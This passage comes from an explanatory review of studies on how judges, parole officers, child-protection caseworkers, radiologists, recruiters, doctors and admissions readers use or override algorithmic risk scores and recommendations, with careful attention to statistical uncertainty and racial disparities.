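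A recommendation can change a judge's decision without changing her estimate of the risk. Albright could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of risk information because of a reform in Kentucky, where judges set bail by phone. A pretrial officer described the defendant and the alleged offense, and could also mention a risk level of low, moderate or high. Starting in June 2011, a law recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants rated low or moderate risk. The formula that produced the levels stayed the same, so a judge who already used them learned nothing new about anyone's risk.

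The legislature's cut-off produced a lenient recommendation in 90% of cases, whereas judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without requiring money. After the reform, the rate of lenient decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%.

Part of this increase might have come from the scores themselves, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases, and still finds the 30–40% increase in lenient decisions for defendants near the cut-off after allowing for the other 20%. Judges also didn't need a formula to see that people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors were low risk, yet lenient decisions for this group rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

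As evidence that recommendations protect judges from blame, Albright notes that New York judges have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. Fear of blame could also explain why judges in the mid-Atlantic city became stricter after a shocking case, since public attention to one crime makes any lenient decision riskier for the judge.

The Kentucky results make new information an unlikely cause, but fear of blame is only one of the remaining explanations. Some judges may have felt a duty to respect the legislature's wishes. Others may have found it easier to agree with the score because an override required a reason, although a phrase such as "flight risk" was enough. Fear of blame also doesn't easily explain why judges in the mid-Atlantic city released defendants in more than half of the cases where the algorithm said to detain them, since those releases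 should expose judges to the most criticism.

#### Who benefited in Kentucky

Judges followed the new recommendation more often for white defendants than for Black defendants. In a 2024 version of the paper, Albright found that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the reform, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had received similar treatment. Afterwards, white defendants in that range were about 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail.

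Most of the racial gap in the recommendation's effect came from differences between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, for defendants of both races. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently, the gap shrank by about three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Across the state, judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded about 4 points less. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may expect a recommendation to protect them less. But the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for whether a county was rural, so some other feature of larger counties may be responsible.

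If every judge had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because they had higher scores on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Before the reform, when judges were strict with nearly everybody, it was between 1 and 2 points. The recommendation applied the same rule to both groups but widened the gap, mostly because judges could choose whether to follow it and those with mainly white defendants did so more often.

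### Sentencing

Sentencing judges may consider other factors besides risk, such as punishment, so it is harder to say whether their overrides are mistakes. For example, young people reoffend more, which raises their scores, but many judges also consider them less to blame.

Albright cites Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* as evidence that officials may respond to an algorithm differently depending on a person's age, and that judges may be more lenient toward white defendants than toward Black defendants with the same score. Leniency toward young defendants could be a legitimate aim that the score leaves out. No lawful aim of sentencing would justify a difference based on race itself, though judges might be responding to other facts that differ between the groups.

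Some judges may barely use a score. Researchers who observed courts and interviewed the people working in them, including Christin (2017) and Pruss (2023), found that officials often use algorithms differently than the designers expected. Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* describes judges' resistance to a tool for predicting reoffending. A judge's decision can match a score she never looked at, so an auditor can't conclude from a match that she used it. Court records seldom show which information a judge considered, so Albright had to estimate how often Kentucky judges used risk levels.

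### Parole supervision

Parole officers make a different kind of override, changing how closely they supervise someone after release. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studies people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm scored each person from 1 to 10 and recommended standard, high or specialized supervision. The study compares 8,352 people whose scores were next to the cut-offs. Officers chose closer supervision than the algorithm recommended for 1,254 of them and lighter supervision for 941.

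People whom officers supervised more closely than the algorithm recommended were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years, depending on what the analysis controlled for. Those supervised less closely were rearrested about as often as people whose officers followed the algorithm. Taken at face value, these results mean that officers prevented crimes with the harsh overrides and saved effort with the lenient ones.

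The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because officers chose whom to override. Assamidanov and Powell argue that the true benefit may be even larger, because the harsh overrides went to riskier people, who had more convictions for violence. But these people were also older and had fewer past arrests for drug and property offenses, so one would expect them to have fewer new arrests of any kind. Adjusting for criminal history reduced the apparent benefit from 8 points to 6, as one would expect if officers had picked people who were already less likely to be arrested.

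According to the study, the state assigned officers to parolees at random. The main analysis compares parolees who received an override with those who did not. It could have made better use of the random assignment by comparing parolees whose officers often override scores with those whose officers seldom do. Even a stronger design would face a problem that bail studies mostly avoid. Closer supervision can itself prevent arrests, so a low arrest rate does not show that the officer correctly identified a dangerous person whom the algorithm missed.

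The overrides also differed by race. Black parolees made up 65% of those who received a harsh override and 57% of those whose officers followed the algorithm. These are raw shares, so differences in offenses or past convictions may explain some of the gap.

### Whether judges defer too much

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign of over-reliance in the courts, and override rates seem to support that finding. Judges rejected over half of the recommendations to detain in the mid-Atlantic city and about 30% of all recommendations in Dane County. In Kentucky, about half of the defendants covered by the lenient recommendation still faced money bail.

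A judge who overrides a third of recommendations could still accept many wrong ones. A proper test of automation bias needs cases where the recommendation is known to be wrong and the judge could have noticed.

Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) came close to such a test with sentencing guidelines, an older and simpler way of turning facts about a case into a recommended sentence. Officials sometimes miscalculated the recommendation, and Albright reports that these errors, whether too high or too low, changed the sentences judges gave. This looks much like automation bias, although judges may defer to guidelines because they see them as closer to law than to a prediction.

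Recommendations appear to have a similar influence in bail courts. Angelova and colleagues report that in the mid-Atlantic city, release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the cut-off where the recommendation changed from release to detain, although defendants just above and below it had similar risk. Immigration officials may respond even more strongly. Albright cites Hausman (2024), who found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency's tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the missing recommendation may not explain the whole drop.

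The bail evidence shows that a judge can override recommendations often and still be strongly influenced by where officials set the cut-off. It does not prove automation bias, because none of it shows judges accepting a recommendation they had good reason to reject. In the mid-Atlantic city, the cut-off's influence probably did more good than harm, because most judges ranked defendants by risk less accurately than the algorithm did. With a poor tool or a badly chosen cut-off, the same influence would make decisions worse, and a high override rate would be falsely reassuring.

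## Caseworkers who screen child-protection reports

The strongest field evidence that people can improve on a risk score comes from a randomized trial of child-protection caseworkers in a large Colorado county (Grimon and Mills 2026, *Better Together?*). Teams of caseworkers made better choices about which families to investigate when they could see a score, even though they did not investigate more of the families who scored high. The teams probably also did better than the score alone, but this is less certain.

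### What the score leaves out

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year and investigate about half of all reports. Staff have only minutes to decide whether to screen each report in. Screening out a report about a child in danger may allow the abuse to continue, while screening in a report about a safe child puts the family through an intrusive and unnecessary investigation.

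Some agencies give their staff a score from 1 to 20 for this decision. The versions in Colorado predict whether a child will enter foster care within two years, using several hundred items from past records. Most of their predictive power comes from the family's earlier contact with child protection. They don't use the new report, so anyone who hears what the caller said has information that the score leaves out. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had much less of this extra information, because they usually decided from a short written report without questioning the defendant.

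Such a score will mislead in predictable cases. A child with no history gets a low score even if the caller describes clear sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. A child whose family has a long history gets a high score even if the new complaint doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

Wildeman and colleagues, who studied transcripts of screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, found caseworkers using several other kinds of knowledge:

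- **Who is calling.** Caseworkers trusted doctors and police officers more than parents in the middle of a divorce.
- **Where the child lives.** Old reports may concern a father the child no longer stays with, while nobody has any record of the mother's new partner.
- **What has changed.** A parent may have just separated, or stopped taking medication.
- **How the facts combine.** Regular drinking did not justify an investigation in their view, but driving the child while drunk did.
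- **What help the family already has.** A social worker or substance abuse counselor may be seeing them.

The score also has an advantage, because it combines hundreds of items that caseworkers don't have time to weigh. They can look up nearly all of them, but a Douglas County team spent about 12 minutes on an average report, and only three of those on the family's history.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

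A software fault in Allegheny County made it possible to test whether staff would follow a wrong score. After the county introduced its tool in August 2016, some database queries returned zeros by mistake, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with the decisions staff made up to December 2017, leaving out reports that the law required the county to investigate.

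If a report's risk score for foster care placement was 18 or more, the default was to screen it in, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out. Staff screened in 66% of the reports that showed this default, but only 57% of those that showed it by mistake.

The contrast was sharper when the displayed score was too low. Among reports showing a score from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then accepted more than half of the under-scored families for services, compared with 15% of the others they visited in that band. Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and outside the top band they treated those reports much like correctly scored ones.

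Staff could notice the errors because they still had the details of the call and the county's own records, which correctly listed the earlier reports that the tool had counted as zero. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed, so De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The tool showed only a score. If it had also displayed "0 earlier reports", staff might have found the fault, or they might have believed the zero and not opened the records.

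Staff may also not have noticed that any scores were wrong. A caseworker who decides from the call and the file, and gives the score little weight, will agree with the correct score more often than with a wrong one, because her judgment and the correct score are based on the same records. This explanation fits well with the finding that, among reports that should have triggered the default, staff investigated about the same share whatever the screen displayed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

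However, the tool did seem to change decisions. Staff investigated 58% of such reports before it arrived and 71% afterwards. If the default alone had caused that rise, the rate should have stayed near 58% for reports that lost the default through the fault. Staff may have learned from the scores in general what a high-risk family looks like, as participants did in Green and Chen's experiment, or something else may have changed at the same time.

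The Allegheny evidence shows that staff with access to the original records can protect families from a miscalculated risk score. It doesn't show whether they can improve on a correctly calculated one, because De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly judged decisions against the score the tool should have displayed.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

Allegheny County acknowledges that its own evaluation of the tool, which relied partly on trends over time, is less robust than a randomized trial. Grimon and Mills' trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children.

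Three or four teams met each weekday morning, each with about five members and at least one supervisor. One person read out the caller's allegation, others looked up the family's history, and another took notes. For a randomly chosen half of the households, the team could then see the tool's score for each child. The team talked until they agreed on a decision. Managers encouraged but did not require teams to check the score, and teams recorded it in their notes for at least 73% of the children for whom it was available.

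A household kept its original assignment if someone reported it again. Many families are reported several times. If a new coin toss had assigned each report, a family with three reports would have had a seven in eight chance of at least one scored review, and the two groups would have become hard to tell apart.

Grimon and Mills measured results with statewide hospital records. Unlike the agency's own data, these records cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. Caseworkers also do not decide which children go to the hospital, whereas they do decide which children enter foster care. Using hospital records therefore avoids much of the selective labels problem that affects studies of bail.

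Children in the group without scores averaged 0.17 hospital admissions for injury, counting from 30 days after the report. Children whose teams could see the score averaged 21% fewer. Substance-related visits and the other four types of visit that Grimon and Mills linked to maltreatment were also less frequent in this group. Their index of harm, which combines all six measures, was 0.05 standard deviations lower. For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than children who did not.

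#### How certain the result is

If the score had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as 21% about 7% of the time (*p* = 0.068). By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a 43% fall in injury admissions to a 2% rise. The estimate has also changed with the analysis, and was a 29% fall in the 2025 version of the paper.

The combined index gives a somewhat firmer result, with a *p*-value of 0.046. Grimon and Mills had registered the six types of visit in advance but not the method of combining them. They tried several other methods and got similar results, with *p*-values between 0.045 and 0.10. They also found a 60% drop in the share of children with extreme levels of harm, from 1.5% to 0.6%, but had not planned that analysis in advance.

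Software errors also disrupted the randomization. Grimon and Mills excluded 238 children whose assignments the system had overwritten. Another 80, who remained in the sample, switched from the group without scores to the group with scores. Under an extreme assumption about those 80, the effect on the index shrinks slightly and its *p*-value rises to 0.10.

Some checks support the result. When teams tried to look up a score but the tool was temporarily unavailable, the children did no better than the group without scores. Total hospital visits barely changed, so families were probably not just avoiding hospitals. Overall, a real benefit is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

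### Better choices without more agreement

Teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they saw the score. They investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, and seeing the scores hardly changed this. An auditor who checked only how often decisions matched scores would have concluded that the teams were ignoring the tool.

Yet teams with the score chose different families to investigate than teams without it. Grimon and Mills infer this from what happened to the children whom teams screened out. Randomization gave the two groups about the same mix of children, so if screened-out children in one group later came to less harm, that group's teams must have left safer children alone and sent investigators to children in more danger. Harm among screened-out children was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the score, a difference that is also on the edge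 of statistical significance.

Investigators' records support the same conclusion. Investigators found an injury on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not. They did not normally see the score, so they are unlikely to have found more injuries simply by looking harder.

#### What the teams talked about

The score summarized the family's history, which may have helped teams by leaving them more time to ask what was different about the current report. In notes from the meetings, teams that could see the score were 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Their meetings were not noticeably longer or shorter.

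These changes are small, and notes are an imperfect record of a conversation. A model predicting from the notes whether a team had access to the score achieved an AUC of 0.55, little better than chance. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that any number on the screen would have worked, simply by reminding teams to think about history.

If this explanation is right, the score affected what the teams looked for, and they did not average it with their own forecasts. Their weight of advice could therefore be close to zero even though the score helped them.

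#### Where the gains came from

Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases. Grimon and Mills used three signs of complexity, which had little overlap. The table shows how much the harm index changed, in standard deviations, when the team could see the score. Negative numbers mean less harm.

| Sign of complexity | Share of children | Change in harm, complex cases | Change in harm, other cases |
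|---|---|---|---|
| Notes express uncertainty | 52% | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Discussion lasted 15 minutes or more | 27% | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Recent hospital visit of a kind linked to maltreatment | 16% | −0.32 | 0.00 |

A summary of the history saves caseworkers more work in complicated cases than in simple ones, where the allegation alone may be enough to decide. But children in complicated cases also came to more harm without the score, so there was more harm to prevent, which may partly explain why the score helped more in those cases.

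### Whether the score could have done as well alone

The law did not allow the trial to make teams follow the score, so Grimon and Mills estimated the best result that an automatic rule could have achieved. They took the children whose teams did not have the score, ranked them by score, and supposed that the agency had investigated the top 30%.

Since the teams investigated high and low scorers at similar rates, the rule would have agreed with them about as often as chance. By a rough calculation, 100 children divide as follows:

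| | Rule would investigate | Rule would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | 9: outcome known | 21: assume they would have been no worse off without a visit |
| **Team did not investigate** | 21: outcome known without a visit, so subtract an assumed benefit | 49: outcome known |

The assumption in the top right favors the rule, because it means that every visit the rule would cancel is useless. For the bottom left, Grimon and Mills tried a range of benefits, from none to very large.

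Even with this help, the rule did slightly worse than teams with the score when an investigation reduced harm by up to one standard deviation, which is about twice the difference between children who entered foster care and those who did not. When the reduction was larger, the two did about equally well. The method favors the rule, so the teams' real advantage is probably larger than the estimate. But the difference was never statistically significant, so the trial does not prove that the teams had an advantage.

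A different tool might also do better than this rule, which ranks children by their chance of entering foster care even though the comparison counts hospital visits. Such a tool could predict harm directly or use the new allegation. Grimon and Mills calculate that a perfect forecaster of harm would beat the teams if investigations were very effective, so a better tool might outperform them.

They also considered a milder rule that would require an investigation only for the very highest scores, much like Allegheny County's default. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams worked without the score and about 0.1 above when they could see it. A mandatory rule might therefore have helped teams working without the score, but teams that could see it had already found most of the children such a rule would catch.

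### Differences between groups and between teams

When teams could not see the score, harm was higher among Black and Hispanic children, girls, and children in households that received food stamps. The gaps were 55% to 82% smaller when teams could see it, but none of the four changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. Grimon and Mills reported in earlier drafts that the changes were highly significant when tested together, but they now attribute that result to a mistake in how their statistical software handled the test.

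The evidence on investigations of Black children is just as fragile. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the score investigated Black children about 43 percentage points more often than other children. For teams with the score, the gap was about 2 points. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. In Grimon and Mills's preregistered version of the analysis, the reduction in the gap was not statistically significant.

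The evidence is stronger for the comparison between the teams and an automatic rule, which would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without a score did. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) links the introduction of the tool in Allegheny County to smaller racial gaps, and Cheng and colleagues (2022) describe staff there working to offset the tool's recommendations.

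Team decisions may have contributed to the Colorado result, but the trial offers little evidence for this. Most teams had four to six members. In larger teams, the score seemed to reduce harm somewhat more, though the difference could easily be chance, and some gaps between groups narrowed more. The agency did not choose team sizes at random, and the trial did not compare teams with caseworkers deciding alone.

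### Results from other counties

#### Northampton County

In a second randomized trial, staff did act more on the highest scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*). When supervisors received a score with the case records, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, while little changed for lower-risk children. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment, and no sign that racial disparities had widened.

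This supports the view that officials can use a score well while keeping their discretion, but the two groups seem to have used it differently. The Northampton supervisors moved toward the score's ranking, while the Colorado teams improved their choices on other grounds. The supervisors were also making a different decision, about how closely to look at a case, and may have had less reason than a screening team to disregard a high score.

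The outcome measures differ too. Later reports may fall because there is less maltreatment, but they may also fall because children in foster care are no longer in the homes that people had been reporting. In Colorado, the number of later reports did not change detectably, and Grimon and Mills argue that they are a noisy measure because they depend on who happens to be watching the family.

#### Douglas County

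An earlier trial in Douglas County, by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, found smaller effects. Teams with the score spent slightly less time on each discussion and were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports. The researchers randomized by team and day, so a family could have a score for one report and none for the next. The pandemic also disrupted the trial, which was too small to detect effects on children. It is therefore weak evidence against the later Colorado result.

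The transcripts that Wildeman and colleagues studied come from this trial. They cover 207 reports from 41 recorded meetings, some with the score and some without. Teams made an initial decision, then looked at the score and reconsidered.

When a score supported a team's decision, the team said so and moved on. Wildeman and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. Teams tended to ignore scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a team that was unsure about a family found a score of 8 equally unhelpful.

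A score of 8 actually indicated a low risk of foster care. The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who entered foster care within two years, which was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. The caseworkers discussed only the 1-to-20 score and seem to have treated its midpoint as a fifty-fifty chance. The teams in Grimon and Mills' study also appear to have discussed only the score.

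When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they usually argued that the tool was wrong because it gave too much weight to old events or to facts such as a parent's drinking, or because it lacked information about the circumstances. Some of these explanations were sound, since the tool had no data on the new allegation. Others were guesses about how the tool worked. For example, several caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the tool did not use them.

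A high score changed the decision in only two of the 207 reports. In one, a score of 16 led a team to look again at unexplained cuts on a child. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable about relying on an investigation that was already open. Overall, scores and decisions were not clearly related.

The people in the transcripts were probably defending their first opinions at times, since nobody looked for faults in a score that agreed with them. But Grimon and Mills also found almost no relationship between scores and decisions, in a trial where children seem to have benefited. Without outcomes for the Douglas County children, nobody can say how many of the explanations were right.

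The timing of the score may help explain the difference. In Douglas County, the team saw the score after it had decided, so the score could only confirm or challenge that decision. In Grimon and Mills' trial, teams saw it after hearing the allegation but before the main discussion, when it could still affect what they looked into. Neither trial varied the timing, so this is only a plausible explanation.

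#### A county where only morning teams had the score

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, afternoon teams could not see the score that morning teams saw. They report that teams with the score screened in fewer low-risk reports and, when they did screen in a low-risk family, were more likely to send it to a gentler form of assessment. Teams with the score did not investigate more high-risk reports. The effects faded over time even though teams consulted the score more often, so staff may have learned from it or stopped taking it seriously.

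This evidence is much weaker than a trial. Haim and Vaithianathan say they compared the change in morning decisions with the change in afternoon decisions after the tool arrived. But they also acknowledge that this kind of comparison was impossible, because unreliable timestamps meant they could not tell morning from afternoon meetings in the earlier period. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average scores were the same. The two sessions probably differed in ways unrelated to the tool. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool that Grimon and Mills tested, so more evaluations by people with no connection to these tools would be useful.

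Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that following the score would have worked better than the teams' decisions because it would have better identified children who later entered foster care. The tool's designers had trained it to predict that outcome. A team with a different goal, such as preventing injuries, would look worse on this test even if it was succeeding.

### Whether risk is the right target

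Every tool described here estimates some kind of risk, but an agency with too few investigators needs to know which visits will do the most good. These are different quantities. For any child, the benefit of a visit is

benefit = (chance of harm without a visit) − (chance of harm with a visit)

Suppose an agency has time for one more visit and must choose between two families. A caseworker already sees the first family every week. In the second, a parent's new partner has just moved in, and nobody from the agency has met him.

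| | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious harm without a new visit | 40% | 15% |
| Chance of serious harm with a new visit | 38% | 5% |
| Cases of harm prevented per 100 such visits | 2 | 10 |

Ranking families by risk can send an investigator to a higher-risk family when a visit would do five times as much good for a lower-risk one. A team that overrides the score to visit the lower-risk family may still fully agree that the other family is at higher risk.

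The Colorado teams did not investigate more high-scoring children, possibly because another visit would have added little for some of them. In the previous year, investigators had already visited 30% of the children with the highest score. Grimon and Mills suggest that teams were judging partly by how much an investigation would help.

Their evidence doesn't establish this. The main test shows that the children whom teams left alone were safer than before, so the teams had become better at judging the risk of harm rather than the risk of foster care. That could account for the whole improvement, even if no one considered how much a visit would help. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how much a visit helped different kinds of children, and the trial was too small to show this.

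The first version of Allegheny County's tool predicted both foster care placement and another report to the hotline, and displayed whichever score was higher. Later versions predict only placement. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that a high score for another report could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. That problem also weakens the evidence from the software fault, because some of the "correct" scores that De-Arteaga and colleagues used as their standard were predictions of another report.

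An agency could try to build a tool that directly predicts how much a visit would help. Analysts would have to compare similar children who did and did not receive a visit, for instance by using differences between strict and lenient teams. The estimates would be much less precise than a risk score, because each is a difference between two uncertain numbers. The agency would also face an ethical problem if visits to families like a child's seldom helped and the tool therefore recommended against visiting, even though the child was in grave danger. The law also generally requires agencies to respond to the alleged conduct and how dangerous it is, not to how useful a visit would be.

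For now, it seems more practical to let the tool estimate risk and ask the team whether a visit would change anything. The team can answer that better because it knows about the new partner and the weekly caseworker. An auditor should then check whether another visit could have made a difference. A high score followed by foster care doesn't by itself show that the team was wrong to screen a child out.

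Risk may still be a good guide for some decisions. In Northampton County, supervisors gave more services to the children with the highest scores, and later reports fell. When a supervisor is choosing among cases, closer scrutiny may help most with the highest-scoring ones, but a screening team is more likely to find that the agency already knows those families well.

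## Doctors, recruiters, admissions readers and benefits officers

The Colorado caseworkers made better choices when they could see a score, but professionals in other fields have mostly not benefited in this way. Radiologists had useful private information but combined it badly with an algorithm's predictions. Recruiters who often overrode a job test hired people who left sooner. Some lawyers rarely opened a tool that was more accurate than they were.

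### Radiologists with useful context

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured what radiologists knew and how well they used it. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past Stanford patients. For each possible condition, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether to treat or follow up. Each read some cases with the X-ray alone, some with the patient's clinical history added, some with an AI system's predictions added, and some with both.

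The AI system, a 2019 academic model called CheXpert, received only the X-ray, so the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results) was private information. That history can change the likely diagnosis. A cloudy patch on the lung may be pus from pneumonia, but cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists. The specialists had also seen the clinical history, which may slightly exaggerate the history's value.

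The AI system had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions and theirs would have reached 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI's predictions lacked. Their estimates moved 4% closer to the specialists' opinion when they saw the clinical history. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the specialists'.

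#### Two mistakes at once

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the odds rule for updating on new evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Someone who updates correctly has b = 1 and d = 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for the information she and the AI share. The radiologists put a weight of about 0.26 on the AI's prediction and 0.88 on their own reading, so they gave the AI far too little weight. That mistake alone would have been fairly harmless, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still improves her assessment.

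The harm came from double counting. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. In an invented example, 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist sees a shadow and estimates 50%, and the AI predicts 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, she takes it as further evidence of disease, with a likelihood ratio of 3.9. Even if she gives that evidence a weight of only 0.26, she raises her estimate to 59%. But if the AI usually predicts more than 30% for X-rays that radiologists put at 50%, its prediction is evidence against disease, and she should have lowered her estimate.

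The table groups the radiologists' readings by how ignoring this overlap would affect the AI's evidence. Error is the absolute difference between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict (0 or 1). The average error was 0.22.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error when the AI's prediction was shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI's evidence looks no stronger than it is | 25% | −0.095 |
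| AI's evidence looks stronger than it is | 52% | +0.032 |
| AI's evidence points the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

The three changes, weighted by their shares of the readings, almost exactly cancel. The average alone would have shown almost no effect, even though the AI helped in a quarter of the readings and hurt in the rest. It helped most when it predicted with confidence that a condition was absent, and did harm when its prediction was in the middle of the range.

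Ignorance of the tool is unlikely to explain the result. The radiologists studied 50 example cases with the AI's output, learned that the AI used only the X-ray, and had to pass a comprehension quiz. Only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, and their experience did not predict which ones. A later analysis that Agarwal and colleagues cite found larger gains among radiologists who had a realistic idea of their own accuracy, which Green and Chen's participants mostly lacked.

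Given these habits, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best arrangement would send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who cannot see its prediction. For cloudy patches on the lung, a radiologist would read 51% of cases, usually without the AI, if missing a patch were harmful enough. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best arrangement would show them the prediction much more often. The experiment did not test whether training could teach them to do this.

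### Recruiters who make exceptions

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms hiring for routine service jobs, similar to data entry or call-center work. Applicants took an online test of skills, personality and fit for the job, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Recruiters had this rating along with the résumé and interview. Their firms encouraged them to use the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

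The test contained useful information. Firms introduced it at different times in different places, and people hired with it stayed in their jobs substantially longer than people hired without it. Longer stays matter to the firms because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after weeks of paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant ahead of a yellow or green one. In data on 445 recruiters and about 91,000 hires, recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar test results. If recruiters had made exceptions only when they had learned something good about an applicant, those who made more of them should have hired better workers.

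Exceptions did not seem to raise output per hour, which the firms had also recorded for about a quarter of the hires. This makes it less likely that these recruiters were looking for productive workers and did not mind if they left early.

The main weakness is the lack of data on job offers. A green applicant who turned down an offer looks the same as one the recruiter passed over. In a town with plenty of better jobs, green applicants might often turn down offers and new workers might often quit, and the recruiter would get the blame for both. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit this problem by comparing similar applicant pools, but recruiters did not make exceptions at random.

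The result also describes recruiters' overall records, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. A recruiter who made five well-founded exceptions and twenty poor ones would still have worse hires on average. The result also doesn't show that frequent overriding is a reliable warning sign elsewhere. In the mid-Atlantic bail court, the stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often.

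### Doctors who depart from guidelines

A treatment guideline resembles a recommendation from a risk score because it turns a few facts about a patient into advice that the doctor may reject. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2020) studied the use of anticoagulants in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The drugs help prevent strokes but make serious bleeding more likely.

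Abaluck and colleagues searched each doctor's notes for the first mention of the guidelines. After that date, the doctor's prescriptions agreed with the guidelines more often, but still far from always. To see whether the remaining departures were justified, they used data from eight randomized trials to estimate how much different kinds of patients benefit from the drugs. Doctors would be right to depart from the guidelines by withholding the drugs from patients who would gain little from them, but most departures were not of this kind. They estimated that stricter adherence could prevent 24% more strokes, a much larger gain than from making more doctors aware of the guidelines.

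This comparison is based on the benefit of treatment, which a child-protection agency would need to know when deciding whom to visit. But it accounts only for differences between patients that the trials measured. A doctor may hesitate because she knows that a patient keeps falling or forgets his pills, and the trial data would not show that she was right.

*Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (2025), by the same team, points out that trials usually exclude higher-risk patients and that guidelines often give no advice on complicated ones, although a fifth of people on Medicare have five or more chronic conditions. A doctor's own knowledge may be most valuable for these patients, but the evidence for judging her departures from guidelines is also weakest for them. The 24% estimate is therefore better evidence about ordinary patients than about complicated ones.

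### Admissions readers and an arbitrary score

Lee and Alvero tested whether arbitrary differences in scores would sway admissions officers at a selective American university. The university had two models that predicted whether it would admit an applicant. They were built in the same way, but one was trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave 73% of the 19,545 applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random.

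Among the 14,305 applicants to whom the models gave different scores, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with their higher score and 4.0% of those shown with their lower one. This difference could easily be due to chance, and it did not grow consistently as the gap between the two scores widened. Lee and Alvero conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions.

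The evidence is imprecise because so few applicants were admitted. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a 6% fall to a 27% rise in an applicant's chances when officers saw the higher score, and a 27% rise would probably matter to an applicant.

The experiment also does not show that the officers recognized the scores as uncertain. They saw one number per applicant, with no sign that a similar model would have given a different one. They may have weighed it sensibly against everything else or ignored it. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which Lee and Alvero take as evidence that the scores affected the officers' decisions. But the same pattern would appear if the officers had ignored the scores, because they and the models were judging much the same applications.

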